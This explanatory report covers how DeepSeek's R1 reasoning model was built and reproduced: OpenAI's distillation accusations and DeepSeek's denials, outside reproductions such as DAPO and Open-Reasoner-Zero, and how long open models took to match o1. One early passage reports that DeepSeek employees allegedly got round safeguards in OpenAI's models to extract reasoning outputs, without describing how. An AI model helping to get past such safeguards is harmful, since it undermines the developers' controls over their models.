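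In April 2025, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. Its report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, relied partly on a letter from an OpenAI executive. As quoted in CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities*, the executive wrote that DeepSeek employees had got round safeguards in OpenAI's models "to extract reasoning outputs". This is OpenAI's most direct support for the claim about o1's reasoning. The executive added that such outputs "can be used" for distillation, which is weaker than stating that DeepSeek had trained R1 on them.

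The committee also reported that some of R1's reasoning structures and phrases resembled those of OpenAI's models, according to CTech (2025). The resemblance could have other causes. OpenAI had published several of o1's chains of thought, DeepSeek had edited R1's reasoning into a conversational style, and R1-Zero began to write "wait" more often as it was rewarded for correct answers.

According to Claims Journal (2025), OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models for grading. This belongs with the claim about other outputs, because a grade can help a developer choose good training examples but contains no reasoning to imitate. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* describes one use of GPT-4o as a grader. To test finished models, DeepSeek had GPT-4o judge whether their answers to 1,120 safety questions were safe. DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness grader on 66,000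 pairs of answers ranked by its own V3. It did not specify who or what labelled the 106,000 examples used to train its safety grader.

OpenAI raised the subject again in a February 2026 memo to the same committee, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories (Seetharaman and Arámburo, 2026, *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models*). The memo seems to be mainly about later models. A Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026) described the alleged purpose as training the next generation of R1, and *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the American think tank FDD, described copying that continued over the previous year. If DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models in 2025, it may well have done so in 2024, but the later conduct would not establish how it trained the original R1.

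Some people in Washington now treat the matter as settled. In written testimony to the committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood said that DeepSeek created R1 through a distillation attack. He cited a DeepSeek paper that described using external data to improve the model, but external data could come from sources other than OpenAI.

### What DeepSeek admitted and denied

DeepSeek directly denied the claim about o1's reasoning in September 2025, when Nature published the peer-reviewed R1 paper. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek's researchers, in exchanges with the referees, stated that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models.

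DeepSeek was more forthcoming about web data. In the revised *DeepSeek-R1*, it wrote that V3-Base had learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledged that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base might have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. Developers often choose especially good text for the cooldown, the final phase of pretraining. DeepSeek said that all its text for this phase came from web crawling and that it had not intentionally included synthetic data generated by OpenAI.

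V3-Base can't have learned to imitate o1 from these pages, because its training text ends in July 2024 and OpenAI released o1-preview that September. The answers must have come from earlier models, such as GPT-4, which did not write long chains of thought like o1's.

OpenAI's outputs could still have helped. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the Nature referees, told Science News that reinforcement learning needs a model that can already guess decently. V3-Base could do so on many problems, and worked answers from OpenAI's models may be part of the reason.

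Outsiders can't measure how much of DeepSeek's training text came from OpenAI's models, because DeepSeek has not released that text. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, found no information on how the company acquires its data. But any developer that trains on recent web pages is likely to take in some text by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's rivals had the same help, so that help is a poor explanation for why DeepSeek was faster than most of them.

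The statement about the cooldown does not cover fine-tuning. According to DeepSeek, the worked reasoning examples for R1 came from R1-Zero and an intermediate version of R1, and V3 tidied some of the text. The roughly 200,000 general examples included material reused from V3's fine-tuning. DeepSeek did not fully trace the sources of that material, so OpenAI's models could have written some of it. But examples of translation or creative writing would hardly explain R1's mathematics scores.

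### Whether R1 needed o1's reasoning

R1-Zero is the best evidence that DeepSeek could have matched o1 without copying its reasoning. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used no worked solutions. The finished R1 learned from worked examples, but scored only 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME. Even if DeepSeek had secretly taken some of those examples from o1, they would explain very little of R1's success in mathematics. They could explain more of its programming results, which improved markedly after the first round of fine-tuning.

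This argument depends on DeepSeek's description of how it trained R1-Zero. Anyone can download the model's parameters, but they don't include a record of the training.

DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B addresses the suspicion that DeepSeek's own base models had been trained on a reasoning model's output. Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B in August 2024, before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 18.1% on AIME 2025, which was held after the base model's release, while Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 4.6%.

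The base model, Qwen2-Math-7B, can't have memorised the answers to the 2025 problems or learned from o1, so its gain on those problems shows that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning without help from o1. But Qwen2-Math-7B may have learned from earlier OpenAI models, and even after training it remained far weaker than R1-Zero. The experiment therefore only modestly supports DeepSeek's account of how it trained the much larger model.

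Two outside researchers found DeepSeek's reply persuasive. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, had reviewed the paper for Nature. Tunstall could not be completely sure that R1 had not been trained on OpenAI examples, but judged from other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without them.

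Tunstall's distinction seems right. The public evidence does not establish whether DeepSeek trained on any of o1's reasoning, but it makes it unlikely that R1's mathematical ability depended on doing so.

### A team that did distil o1

The Shanghai Jiao Tong University group had shown in November 2024 how much distillation from o1 could improve a strong base model. In the group's second *O1 Replication Journey* paper, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) stopped generating examples with tree search and instead used solutions from OpenAI's o1 models.

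The researchers started with Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an Alibaba model already trained heavily on mathematics. They chose olympiad-level problems with numerical answers and removed proofs and problems that needed pictures. GPT-4o mini rewrote existing solutions to make them longer and more detailed, and a first round of fine-tuning on these taught the model the format. In a second round, they fine-tuned it on tens of thousands of solutions derived from o1, and they used no reinforcement learning in either round.

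| Model | AIME 2024, problems solved | MATH (500 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 of 30 | 85.5% |
| Distilled 72B model | 13 of 30 | 87.2% |
| o1-mini | 21 of 30 | 90.0% |

The paper's subtitle says the model surpassed o1-preview, but its lead on AIME was a single problem. OpenAI itself reported 44.6% for o1-preview, equivalent to 13.4 problems, which is slightly more than the distilled model solved. It is fairer to call the two models equal. The group had still caught up with o1-preview in mathematics about ten weeks after its release, using ordinary fine-tuning.

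Huang and colleagues warned that a distilled model is limited by the abilities of its teacher, and their own model did not come close to o1-mini, the better of the two o1 models then on sale. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, above o1-mini's 70% (21 out of 30) and well above o1-preview. OpenAI did not release the full o1 until December, which left DeepSeek little time to collect solutions from a model as good as R1. Simple imitation therefore can't easily explain R1, although a developer could start with distilled examples and then improve the model through reinforcement learning.

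The group also tested whether the benefits spread beyond mathematics. They had GPT-4o mini translate about 5,000 of the solutions into Chinese and fine-tuned a general Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples. The model learned to answer more thoroughly, and its scores on two tests of open-ended answers rose from 81.6 to 88.0 and from 77.2 to 87.2. But its accuracy on a set of Chinese factual questions fell from 69.1% to 62.7%, and its score on one of three safety tests fell from 92.0 to 86.5.

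Huang and colleagues published the result partly as a warning. They believed many groups were distilling o1 without admitting it, which made it hard to tell who had made technical progress. They also feared that researchers who relied on a stronger company's model would stop developing new methods, and that students would not learn to solve problems from first principles. They listed DeepSeek among the organisations that had recently announced o1-like models, but did not accuse it of distillation.

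### What hiding the chains of thought achieved

OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought, so rivals could not simply download them and train on them. But customers still saw o1's answers, which often set out the solution step by step, and Nolan noted that these might be enough to help train a competing model. The Shanghai group's result suggests that the o1-derived text they obtained was very useful for training.

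Hiding the chains of thought probably made distillation less efficient. The Renmin team's 32-billion-parameter model, which had learned from 3,900 fully visible chains, solved 14 of the 30 AIME problems. The Shanghai group's model solved 13, although it was more than twice as large, started from a base specialised in mathematics and learned from many times as many examples. The two groups used different problems and methods, so the visibility of the reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference.

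OpenAI's secrecy gave no protection against a company that generated its own chains of thought and rewarded the correct ones, because this method did not require access to o1.

### The dispute in 2026

By 2026 the argument had widened from DeepSeek to Chinese AI as a whole. In September, US authorities accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The Next Web reported that the agencies' advisory named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's terms restrict customers' use of its models' output to develop competing models.

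Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and reported in November that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Some companies were open about it. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. The paper shows that a Chinese developer used OpenAI's outputs, but not that it copied o1's reasoning.

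Sources disagreed about how much distillation had contributed to Chinese models' progress. A US official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of the three gave figures, and they were describing the Chinese industry in general, almost two years after R1's release.

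## What happened when others tried to reproduce R1

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper named the algorithm, the rewards and the order of the training stages, so groups trying to reproduce R1 did not have to guess at the method, as they had with o1. They still lacked the training problems, the code and most of the settings. Outside teams had simple versions working within days, but took about eight weeks to match DeepSeek's own result on a mid-sized model.

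### TinyZero's number puzzle

*TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the R1-Zero experiment on a number puzzle, and its code was online by 24 January, four days after R1's release. In the puzzle, which comes from the television game show Countdown, players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, they can make 46 from 3, 7 and 25 with 25 + 3 × 7. A short program can check any answer, so the puzzle suits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

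The team used small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. One of its published set-ups trains a 3-billion-parameter model on two GPUs. According to Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, a progress report from another reproduction project, anyone could watch such a model reach its own "aha moment" for less than $30.

The experiment showed that the basic training loop was easy to write and worked on a very small model, but it gave no reason to expect high scores on competition mathematics. Some of the press nevertheless took it to mean that R1 itself cost almost nothing to copy. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reported that the Berkeley researchers claimed to have replicated the R1 model, although it also quoted Jiayi Pan, who led the work, as saying they had reproduced R1-Zero "in the CountDown game".

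### Open-R1 and the models distilled from R1

Hugging Face started Open-R1 about a week after R1's release to rebuild everything DeepSeek had left out. In its launch post, Hugging Face listed the gaps: how DeepSeek had selected its reasoning data, which training settings worked for models of different sizes, and how to trade computing power against data. Hugging Face planned to first reproduce the small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, then the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and finally the whole multi-stage process.

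Even distillation required some engineering, because collecting R1's solutions meant running the model. The answers in one public collection averaged 6,000 tokens, and some exceeded 20,000. Hugging Face could fit R1 on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, but that left enough memory to generate only eight answers at a time. With 32 chips, it could generate 32 answers at a time. The team at first sent problems in batches, which left chips idle while the slowest answers finished. DeepSeek had found a similar problem during training. Hugging Face fixed it by sending problems in a steady stream instead.

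By 10 February, Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) had produced 800,000 solutions to 400,000 mathematics problems on 512 H100s. An automatic checker accepted at least one solution for about 55% of the problems. A second language model compared some of the rejected answers with the reference answers and recovered another 28,000 problems. The released collection covers about 220,000 problems.

Hugging Face then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on part of this data and announced that it matched DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. The new model scored 90.6% on MATH, and DeepSeek's scored 91.6%. On AIME 2024, the new model scored 36.7% and DeepSeek's scored 43.3%, a difference of two problems out of 30.

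DeepSeek had reported 55.5% for that distilled model, and Hugging Face later measured 50.8% by averaging over 64 answers per problem. The same model thus scored 43.3%, 50.8% and 55.5% on AIME in different tests. Gaps of a few points between reproductions mean little unless the same people tested both models in the same way.

Hugging Face completed the first step on 26 May, 126 days after R1's release. It had trained a new model on 350,000 of R1's solutions in mathematics, programming and science. Hugging Face reports in *OpenR1-Distill-7B* that the new model scored 52.7% on AIME, compared with 51.3% for DeepSeek's model in the same test, but scored 4.5 points lower than DeepSeek's on MATH. The project has not announced that it finished the other two steps.

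Other groups found they needed far less data. Hugging Face described two collections, s1K (1,000 examples) and LIMO (817 examples), that were enough to bring out strong reasoning in existing models. The s1K solutions came from a Google reasoning model, so R1 was not the only possible teacher. The LIMO paper suggested that a model with enough mathematical knowledge from pretraining needs only a few good examples of how to use that knowledge.

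A developer could also start with a distilled model and improve it through reinforcement learning, as the Chinese company Skywork did with DeepSeek's distilled models. Skywork reported that its 32-billion-parameter model scored 79.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.9% for the distilled model and 79.8% for R1. On AIME 2025, its model scored 69.0% and R1 70.0%. A much smaller model could nearly match R1 in competition mathematics, but only by starting from a model trained on R1's own solutions.

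### SimpleRL-Zoo's ten base models

The projects that repeated R1-Zero had no such help, since they trained base models on rewards alone. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports this training on ten base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The group, based at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, had posted its first results on 25 January. It said then that it had done many of the experiments before R1 came out, so it was another team already working towards the method.

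They trained each model with GRPO on about 8,000 problems from two public collections, GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The table shows five of the models before and after training, with AIME scores averaged over 32 attempts.

| Base model | MATH before | MATH after | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.6% | 23.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
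| DeepSeekMath-7B | 19.4% | 39.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 43.6% | 70.6% | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6% | 78.2% | 0.3% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.6% | 82.4% | 4.5% | 27.2% |

The recipe raised every model's score on MATH, but the final score depended largely on the base model. After training, Llama-3.1-8B still scored far lower than the similar-sized Qwen model had before training.

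The training was cheap. HKUST NLP's *simpleRL reason* reports that the 32-billion-parameter runs used 64 H100s for a day and a half, or about 2,300 chip-hours. That would cost about $4,600 at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for R1.

Zeng and colleagues also found that some of the methods in DeepSeek's paper did not work on weaker models. DeepSeek had rewarded R1-Zero for formatting its answers correctly. When the Hong Kong team penalised answers in the wrong format, Llama-3.1-8B focused on formatting, wrote longer and longer answers and failed to improve. Weak base models often break the format while reasoning correctly, so the penalty discouraged good attempts.

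The difficulty of the training problems mattered for a similar reason. Mistral-7B collapsed when trained on the hardest MATH problems because it rarely received a reward, while Qwen2.5-7B did worse when trained on easy ones. Developers therefore have to find the right range of difficulty for each base model.

In another test, the team fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on ordinary short solutions before reinforcement learning. Its scores rose faster at first but levelled off lower, and longer fine-tuning made this worse. The result doesn't contradict DeepSeek's, because R1's cold start used long chains of thought with checking and corrections, but it shows that advice to fine-tune first should specify what kind of examples to use.

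### Open-Reasoner-Zero and the older algorithm

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, matched DeepSeek's own result with the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek had reported 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and Open-Reasoner-Zero reached 48.1%. It also scored slightly higher on MATH (92.2% against 91.6%) and GPQA Diamond (55.5% against 55.0%).

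The team used PPO, the older algorithm, instead of GRPO. Training was slow and unstable when PPO's $\lambda$ setting was at the common value of 0.95, but steady at 1.0. DeepSeek did not publish the same finding until September 2025, so for half a year anyone who wanted to use PPO for this purpose had to discover it themselves or learn it from another outside group.

Hu and colleagues dropped two other parts of DeepSeek's method, the format reward and the penalty for drifting from a reference model. In their tests, training without the penalty gave better scores and used less computation.

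The team needed much more data than Zeng and colleagues did. Scores soon stopped rising when it trained on only the 7,500 training problems from MATH, so it assembled about 129,000 problems in mathematics and logic. After 1,100 training steps, it selected about 13,000 problems that the model had solved fewer than four times in 64 attempts, and trained on those for another 100 steps. The final AIME score was 21 points higher than Zeng and colleagues got from the same base model. More data was probably only part of the reason, because the two groups also used different algorithms and amounts of training.

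Hu and colleagues stressed that they had needed a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but the amount of work in a step varies with the batch size. Each of their steps used 8,192 answers, and a run with smaller batches would take more steps to process the same number. The paper does not state how many chips the team used, so outsiders can't compare the cost.

The model scored 36.0% on AIME 2025. Alibaba released the base model before that competition, so memorised answers can't explain the result.

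### How DAPO closed a 17-point gap

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, ran the most informative comparison. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B and got 30% on AIME, 17 points below the score DeepSeek reported. They suspected that DeepSeek's paper had omitted critical details, and noted that other groups had run into similar trouble. On 17 March 2025, 56 days after R1's release, they published a method that reached 50%, along with its code and data.

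They added five changes one at a time, and each score in the table includes all the changes above it.

| Version | AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% | – |
| Overlong filtering | 36% | 6 |
| Clip-Higher | 38% | 2 |
| Soft overlong punishment | 41% | 3 |
| Token-level loss | 42% | 1 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50% | 8 |

#### Overlong filtering

Any training run needs a maximum answer length, which was 20,480 tokens here. Developers usually cut off longer answers and mark them wrong, but this can discourage good reasoning that ran out of room. Overlong filtering leaves these unfinished answers out of the update. With this change, training became more stable and the score rose by six points.

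#### Clip-Higher

GRPO limits how much one update can raise a token's probability, usually to 1.2 times its previous value. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of writing "wait" after a mistake in the potato problem, and a 90% chance of carrying on. One update can then raise the chance of "wait" only to 1.2%. The limit has no effect on the more likely token, since 1.2 × 90% is more than 100%.

Training therefore strengthens common habits easily but rare ones hardly at all. In the plain GRPO run, the model's answers to a problem soon became nearly identical, which left little for GRPO to compare. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 1.28 and kept the lower limit at 0.8. The answers stayed more varied, and the score rose by two points.

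#### Soft overlong punishment

The team then brought back a penalty for length, but made it gradual. For an answer of $\ell$ tokens, the penalty is

$$R_{\text{length}}(\ell)=\begin{cases}0 & \ell\le 16{,}384\\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384-\ell}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384<\ell\le 20{,}480\\[6pt] -1 & \ell>20{,}480.\end{cases}$$

A correct answer normally earned 1 and a wrong one −1. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty zone, would earn 0.5. The penalty thus began before the answer reached the length limit. Adding this gradual penalty raised the model's score by three points.

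#### Token-level loss

The original GRPO averages the loss first over the tokens within each answer, then over the answers, so every answer has the same weight. If one answer has 1,000 tokens and another 10,000, each token in the longer one counts a tenth as much. Training then does little to reinforce good long solutions or to discourage long ones that repeat themselves or turn into gibberish.

Yu and colleagues gave every token the same weight. This added only one point, but they kept the change because training was steadier and answer length grew more healthily.

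#### Dynamic sampling

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from problems it always solves, and these become more common during training, so the useful share of each batch shrinks.

The fix, called dynamic sampling, is to generate extra answers, discard problems whose answers all got the same result, and continue until the batch holds 512 problems with mixed results. The extra answers added little time, since the slowest answers already determined how long each round took, and the model needed fewer steps to reach the same score. Dynamic sampling gave the largest gain, eight points.

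#### How much the DAPO table proves

Yu and colleagues also removed the penalty for drifting from a reference model. They prepared 17,000 problems with whole-number answers, so that the checking program could read them reliably. If the original answer was $11-2\sqrt{6}$, for example, a language model rewrote the question so that the answer was 11 + 2 + 6 = 19.

The table shows that such details can add 20 points, but not how much each would add alone. Dynamic sampling came last and might have added more or less if it had come earlier. The paper reports only one sequence of changes, and averaging results over 32 attempts per problem doesn't remove the variation between training runs. The table also doesn't show that DeepSeek used the same five changes. DeepSeek could have reached 47% with other data, longer answers or more training.

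*JustRL* (2025) suggests that not all five are essential. Its deliberately simple recipe kept the higher clipping limit but left out dynamic sampling and the length penalty. *JustRL* trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on DAPO's problems, using 32 chips for about 15 days, and got competitive results. The recipe was adopted in 2026 for another small model, MiniCPM5-1B. However, *JustRL* started from models that had already learned to reason by distillation, and a base model may need more help.

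### How much the base model could already do

All the reproductions that matched DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter result used Qwen2.5. These results became harder to interpret once researchers looked more closely at what the Qwen models could do before any reinforcement learning.

#### Reflection before training

In February 2025, researchers at Sea AI Lab in Singapore showed that simple prompts could make base models question and correct their own work. Hugging Face said the "aha moment" might come more from the base model than from reinforcement learning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues reported similar self-correction in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek had trained to make R1-Zero.

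Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o label behaviors such as checking and backtracking in the models' solutions. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B showed these behaviors before training, which hardly changed their frequency. In Mistral-Small-24B, checking and backtracking rose from almost none to about 50% of solutions. So training can make these behaviors common in a model that rarely shows them, but most reproductions used models that already showed them often.

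Yu and colleagues, by contrast, saw virtually no checking from Qwen2.5-32B early in training and clear examples later. They illustrated this with individual solutions, which are weaker evidence than Zeng and colleagues' systematic counts of behaviors. The two groups also used different prompts, which could have affected how the base model wrote.

#### Many attempts at the same problem

A second test compares the base model with the trained one when both get many attempts. The measure is called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ each time, its chance of at least one success is

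$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model solves a problem in a single attempt with probability $p$ = 1%, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A model can therefore have an ability that a single attempt would rarely show.

Suppose a base model has a 30% chance of solving each of nine problems and a 1% chance of solving a tenth. On average, it solves 27% of the problems in one attempt and 99% within 256 attempts. If training raises the nine chances to 80% and lowers the tenth to zero, those averages become 72% and 90%. The trained model is much more reliable on the nine problems but can no longer solve the tenth.

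Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when $k$, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but fewer when it was large. Distilled models could solve problems that the base model could not, because they had learned reasoning from a stronger teacher. In February 2024, DeepSeek had drawn a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning on its small mathematics model.

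Zeng and colleagues got the opposite result with Mistral-Small-24B, which had hardly ever checked its work before training. The trained model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of the base model for every $k$ up to 128. A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing methods more reliable in a model that already has them, but can add more to a model that almost entirely lacks them.

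AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model given hundreds of attempts can sometimes reach the right one through faulty reasoning. Counting only solutions with sound reasoning would favor the trained models, but it would require someone to judge the reasoning.

#### Random and wrong rewards

For *Spurious Rewards* (2025), a group led by the University of Washington trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness.

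| Reward | Gain on MATH, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Only answers that match a wrong label | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the ability must have been in the model already. The researchers traced much of the gain to the model's habit of reasoning by writing Python code without running it. Solutions that used code were more often right, and their share of all solutions rose from 65% to over 90%.

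GRPO's clipping can explain how random rewards strengthened this habit. Clipping limits each update, and Yu and colleagues had pointed out that it restricts rare tokens more than common ones. Repeated updates therefore tend to favor whatever the model already does most, even when rewards are random. Without clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain.

The same rewards often failed with Llama and OLMo, two other families of models, so a method that works on Qwen may work because of Qwen itself. Qwen may also have memorised the test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH test question, and it completed more than half of the questions word for word. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards improved the model.

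These results weaken any claim that rests on a small Qwen model's MATH score. They cast less doubt on Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO, whose AIME gains were much larger than any shown to come from a change of habit, and on R1-Zero, which started from a different base model.

#### When reinforcement learning adds something new

Later work suggests that the answer depends on the length of training and the choice of problems. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles for much longer than most academic groups do. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it got. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weak.

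That starting model had been distilled from R1, so its earlier training is hard to trace. In December 2025, Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this difficulty in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by pretraining small models on artificial problems whose contents they controlled. Reinforcement learning produced new ability, measured with 128 attempts, only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems were hard but not quite out of reach. Training on problems the model had already mastered made it more consistent, while problems far beyond its ability gave it too little reward to learn from.

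The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. If a model learns to combine two familiar steps and can then solve a problem it had almost no chance of solving before, it has gained something useful, even if it learned each step in pretraining. Either way, a company trying to reproduce R1 needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally.

### Which choices raise the ceiling

None of the early projects could tell whether a change made a model better in the end or only made it improve sooner. A team led by Meta addressed this in October 2025 with a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, nearly three times the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for R1. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues fitted each training run to an S-shaped curve:

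$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R(C)$ is the share of test problems solved after an amount of compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the share at the start. $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the total gain, and $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose two recipes both start at 20%, with $B=1$. The first has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway from 20% to that ceiling after 250 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 60% but needs 1,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. The first leads by 44% to 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours, but the second leads by 50% to 48% after 3,000. A group that could run only the shorter test would choose the recipe with the lower ceiling.

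Khatri and colleagues found that the form of the loss function and the numerical precision of the model's final layer changed the performance ceiling. Larger models, larger batches and longer answers raised it. The way the loss is averaged over tokens, the scaling of advantages, the order of the problems and the length penalty mostly affected how quickly performance improved.

Two of DAPO's five changes, the token-level loss and the soft length penalty, are of kinds that mainly affect how quickly scores improve during training, but they could still make a real difference to the score after a short run. The study also found loss functions with a higher maximum score than DAPO's.

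The team combined the best choices into one recipe and predicted the rest of a run from its early part, which worked for a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. A large laboratory can test ideas on smaller runs and commit its computing power with more confidence, but it must first pay for experiments to learn which curves to trust. Outsiders got much of that knowledge from the study, nine months after R1.

### What the R1 paper conveyed

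DeepSeek's paper settled which method to use, a question that had occupied many groups in the autumn of 2024. None of the reproductions that trained base models on rewards used tree search or a step grader. Their researchers could concentrate on making one method work, and those who used small models and public problems succeeded almost immediately.

They had to work out for themselves how to choose problems of the right difficulty, handle unfinished answers, keep answers varied and set the clipping limits. This is partly tacit knowledge that a written recipe doesn't convey, but much of it turned out to be easy to write down. Once Hu, Yu and their colleagues had published their settings, code and data, the next group could use them. DeepSeek published many of its settings in September, and could have saved others much of this work by doing so in January.

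ByteDance, which had experienced engineers and plenty of chips, matched DeepSeek's experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model within eight weeks. A university group working alone would probably need longer, and the eight weeks did not include reproducing R1 itself. DAPO reached 50% on AIME, while R1-Zero had reached 77.9% with a much larger base model and about 101,000 chip-hours of training, some 44 times as many as SimpleRL-Zoo's largest runs.

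DeepSeek's distilled 32B model, which anyone could download the day R1 was released, scored 72.6%. None of the reproductions that trained Qwen2.5-32B on rewards alone came close to that score.

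## How many months the catch-up took

Open-weight models caught up with o1 in 46 to 258 days, depending on which dates one compares. Hardly anyone disputes the dates themselves, but published estimates differ because analysts choose different models as the start and end points and use different tests to decide whether two models are equal.

### Which dates to compare

OpenAI and DeepSeek each showed a preview months before the full model, so there are several possible start and end dates.

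| Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview, 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview, 27 November 2024 | 76 |
| o1-preview and the full o1's first scores, 12 September 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Release of the full o1, 5 December 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 46 |

DeepSeek had a roughly comparable model, R1-Lite-Preview, running 69 days after OpenAI announced o1, but did not release its weights. Alibaba released the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview a week later.

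OpenAI had the full o1 on sale for 46 days before a free alternative appeared. That gap is a poor measure of how long DeepSeek needed, because DeepSeek had known o1's scores and general approach since September.

The most useful figure for judging how long OpenAI's secrecy protected its lead is 130 days, the time from the first public evidence that the method worked to the first open-weight model with scores close to the full o1's. This figure leaves out OpenAI's private head start. In a November 2024 online discussion, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* (2024), one commenter wanted to count from mid-2023, when OpenAI was reportedly already working on Q*. The commenter concluded that DeepSeek was still half a year to a year behind, the usual estimate for Chinese laboratories.

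By the time R1 came out, OpenAI had already announced its next reasoning model, o3. It did so on 20 December 2024, 15 days after releasing the full o1 and 31 days before R1. According to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models*, o3 scored 96.7% on AIME 2024 and had a Codeforces rating of 2,727. R1's figures were 79.8% and 2,029. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o3 solved 25.2%, while existing models had solved 2%.

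ARC Prize, an outside organisation, had tested o3 before the announcement. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on a test of unfamiliar puzzles, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. With about 172 times as much computation, o3 scored 87.5%. OpenAI had trained this version on some of the test's public examples, which may explain part of the gain over GPT-4o.

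R1 matched o1, which OpenAI had already surpassed with o3. OpenAI did not release o3 to customers until 16 April 2025, 117 days after announcing it, and confirmed to ARC Prize that the released model was not the one ARC Prize had tested.

Open-weight developers took longer to match o3 than o1. In the May 2026 edition of its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI gave the released o3 a score of 147.3. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, scored 148.2. Open-weight models therefore passed o3 no later than 286 days after its release, or 403 days after its announcement. The uncertainty in both scores is larger than the difference between them, so an earlier model may have matched o3.

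### 130 days or eight and a half months

Two analyses from 2026 give very different figures for how long the catch-up took. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 at 130 days behind the closed frontier. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, calculates that open-weight models took 8.5 months to catch up with o1. It counts o1 as matched only by the R1 update that DeepSeek released on 28 May 2025, 258 days after o1-preview.

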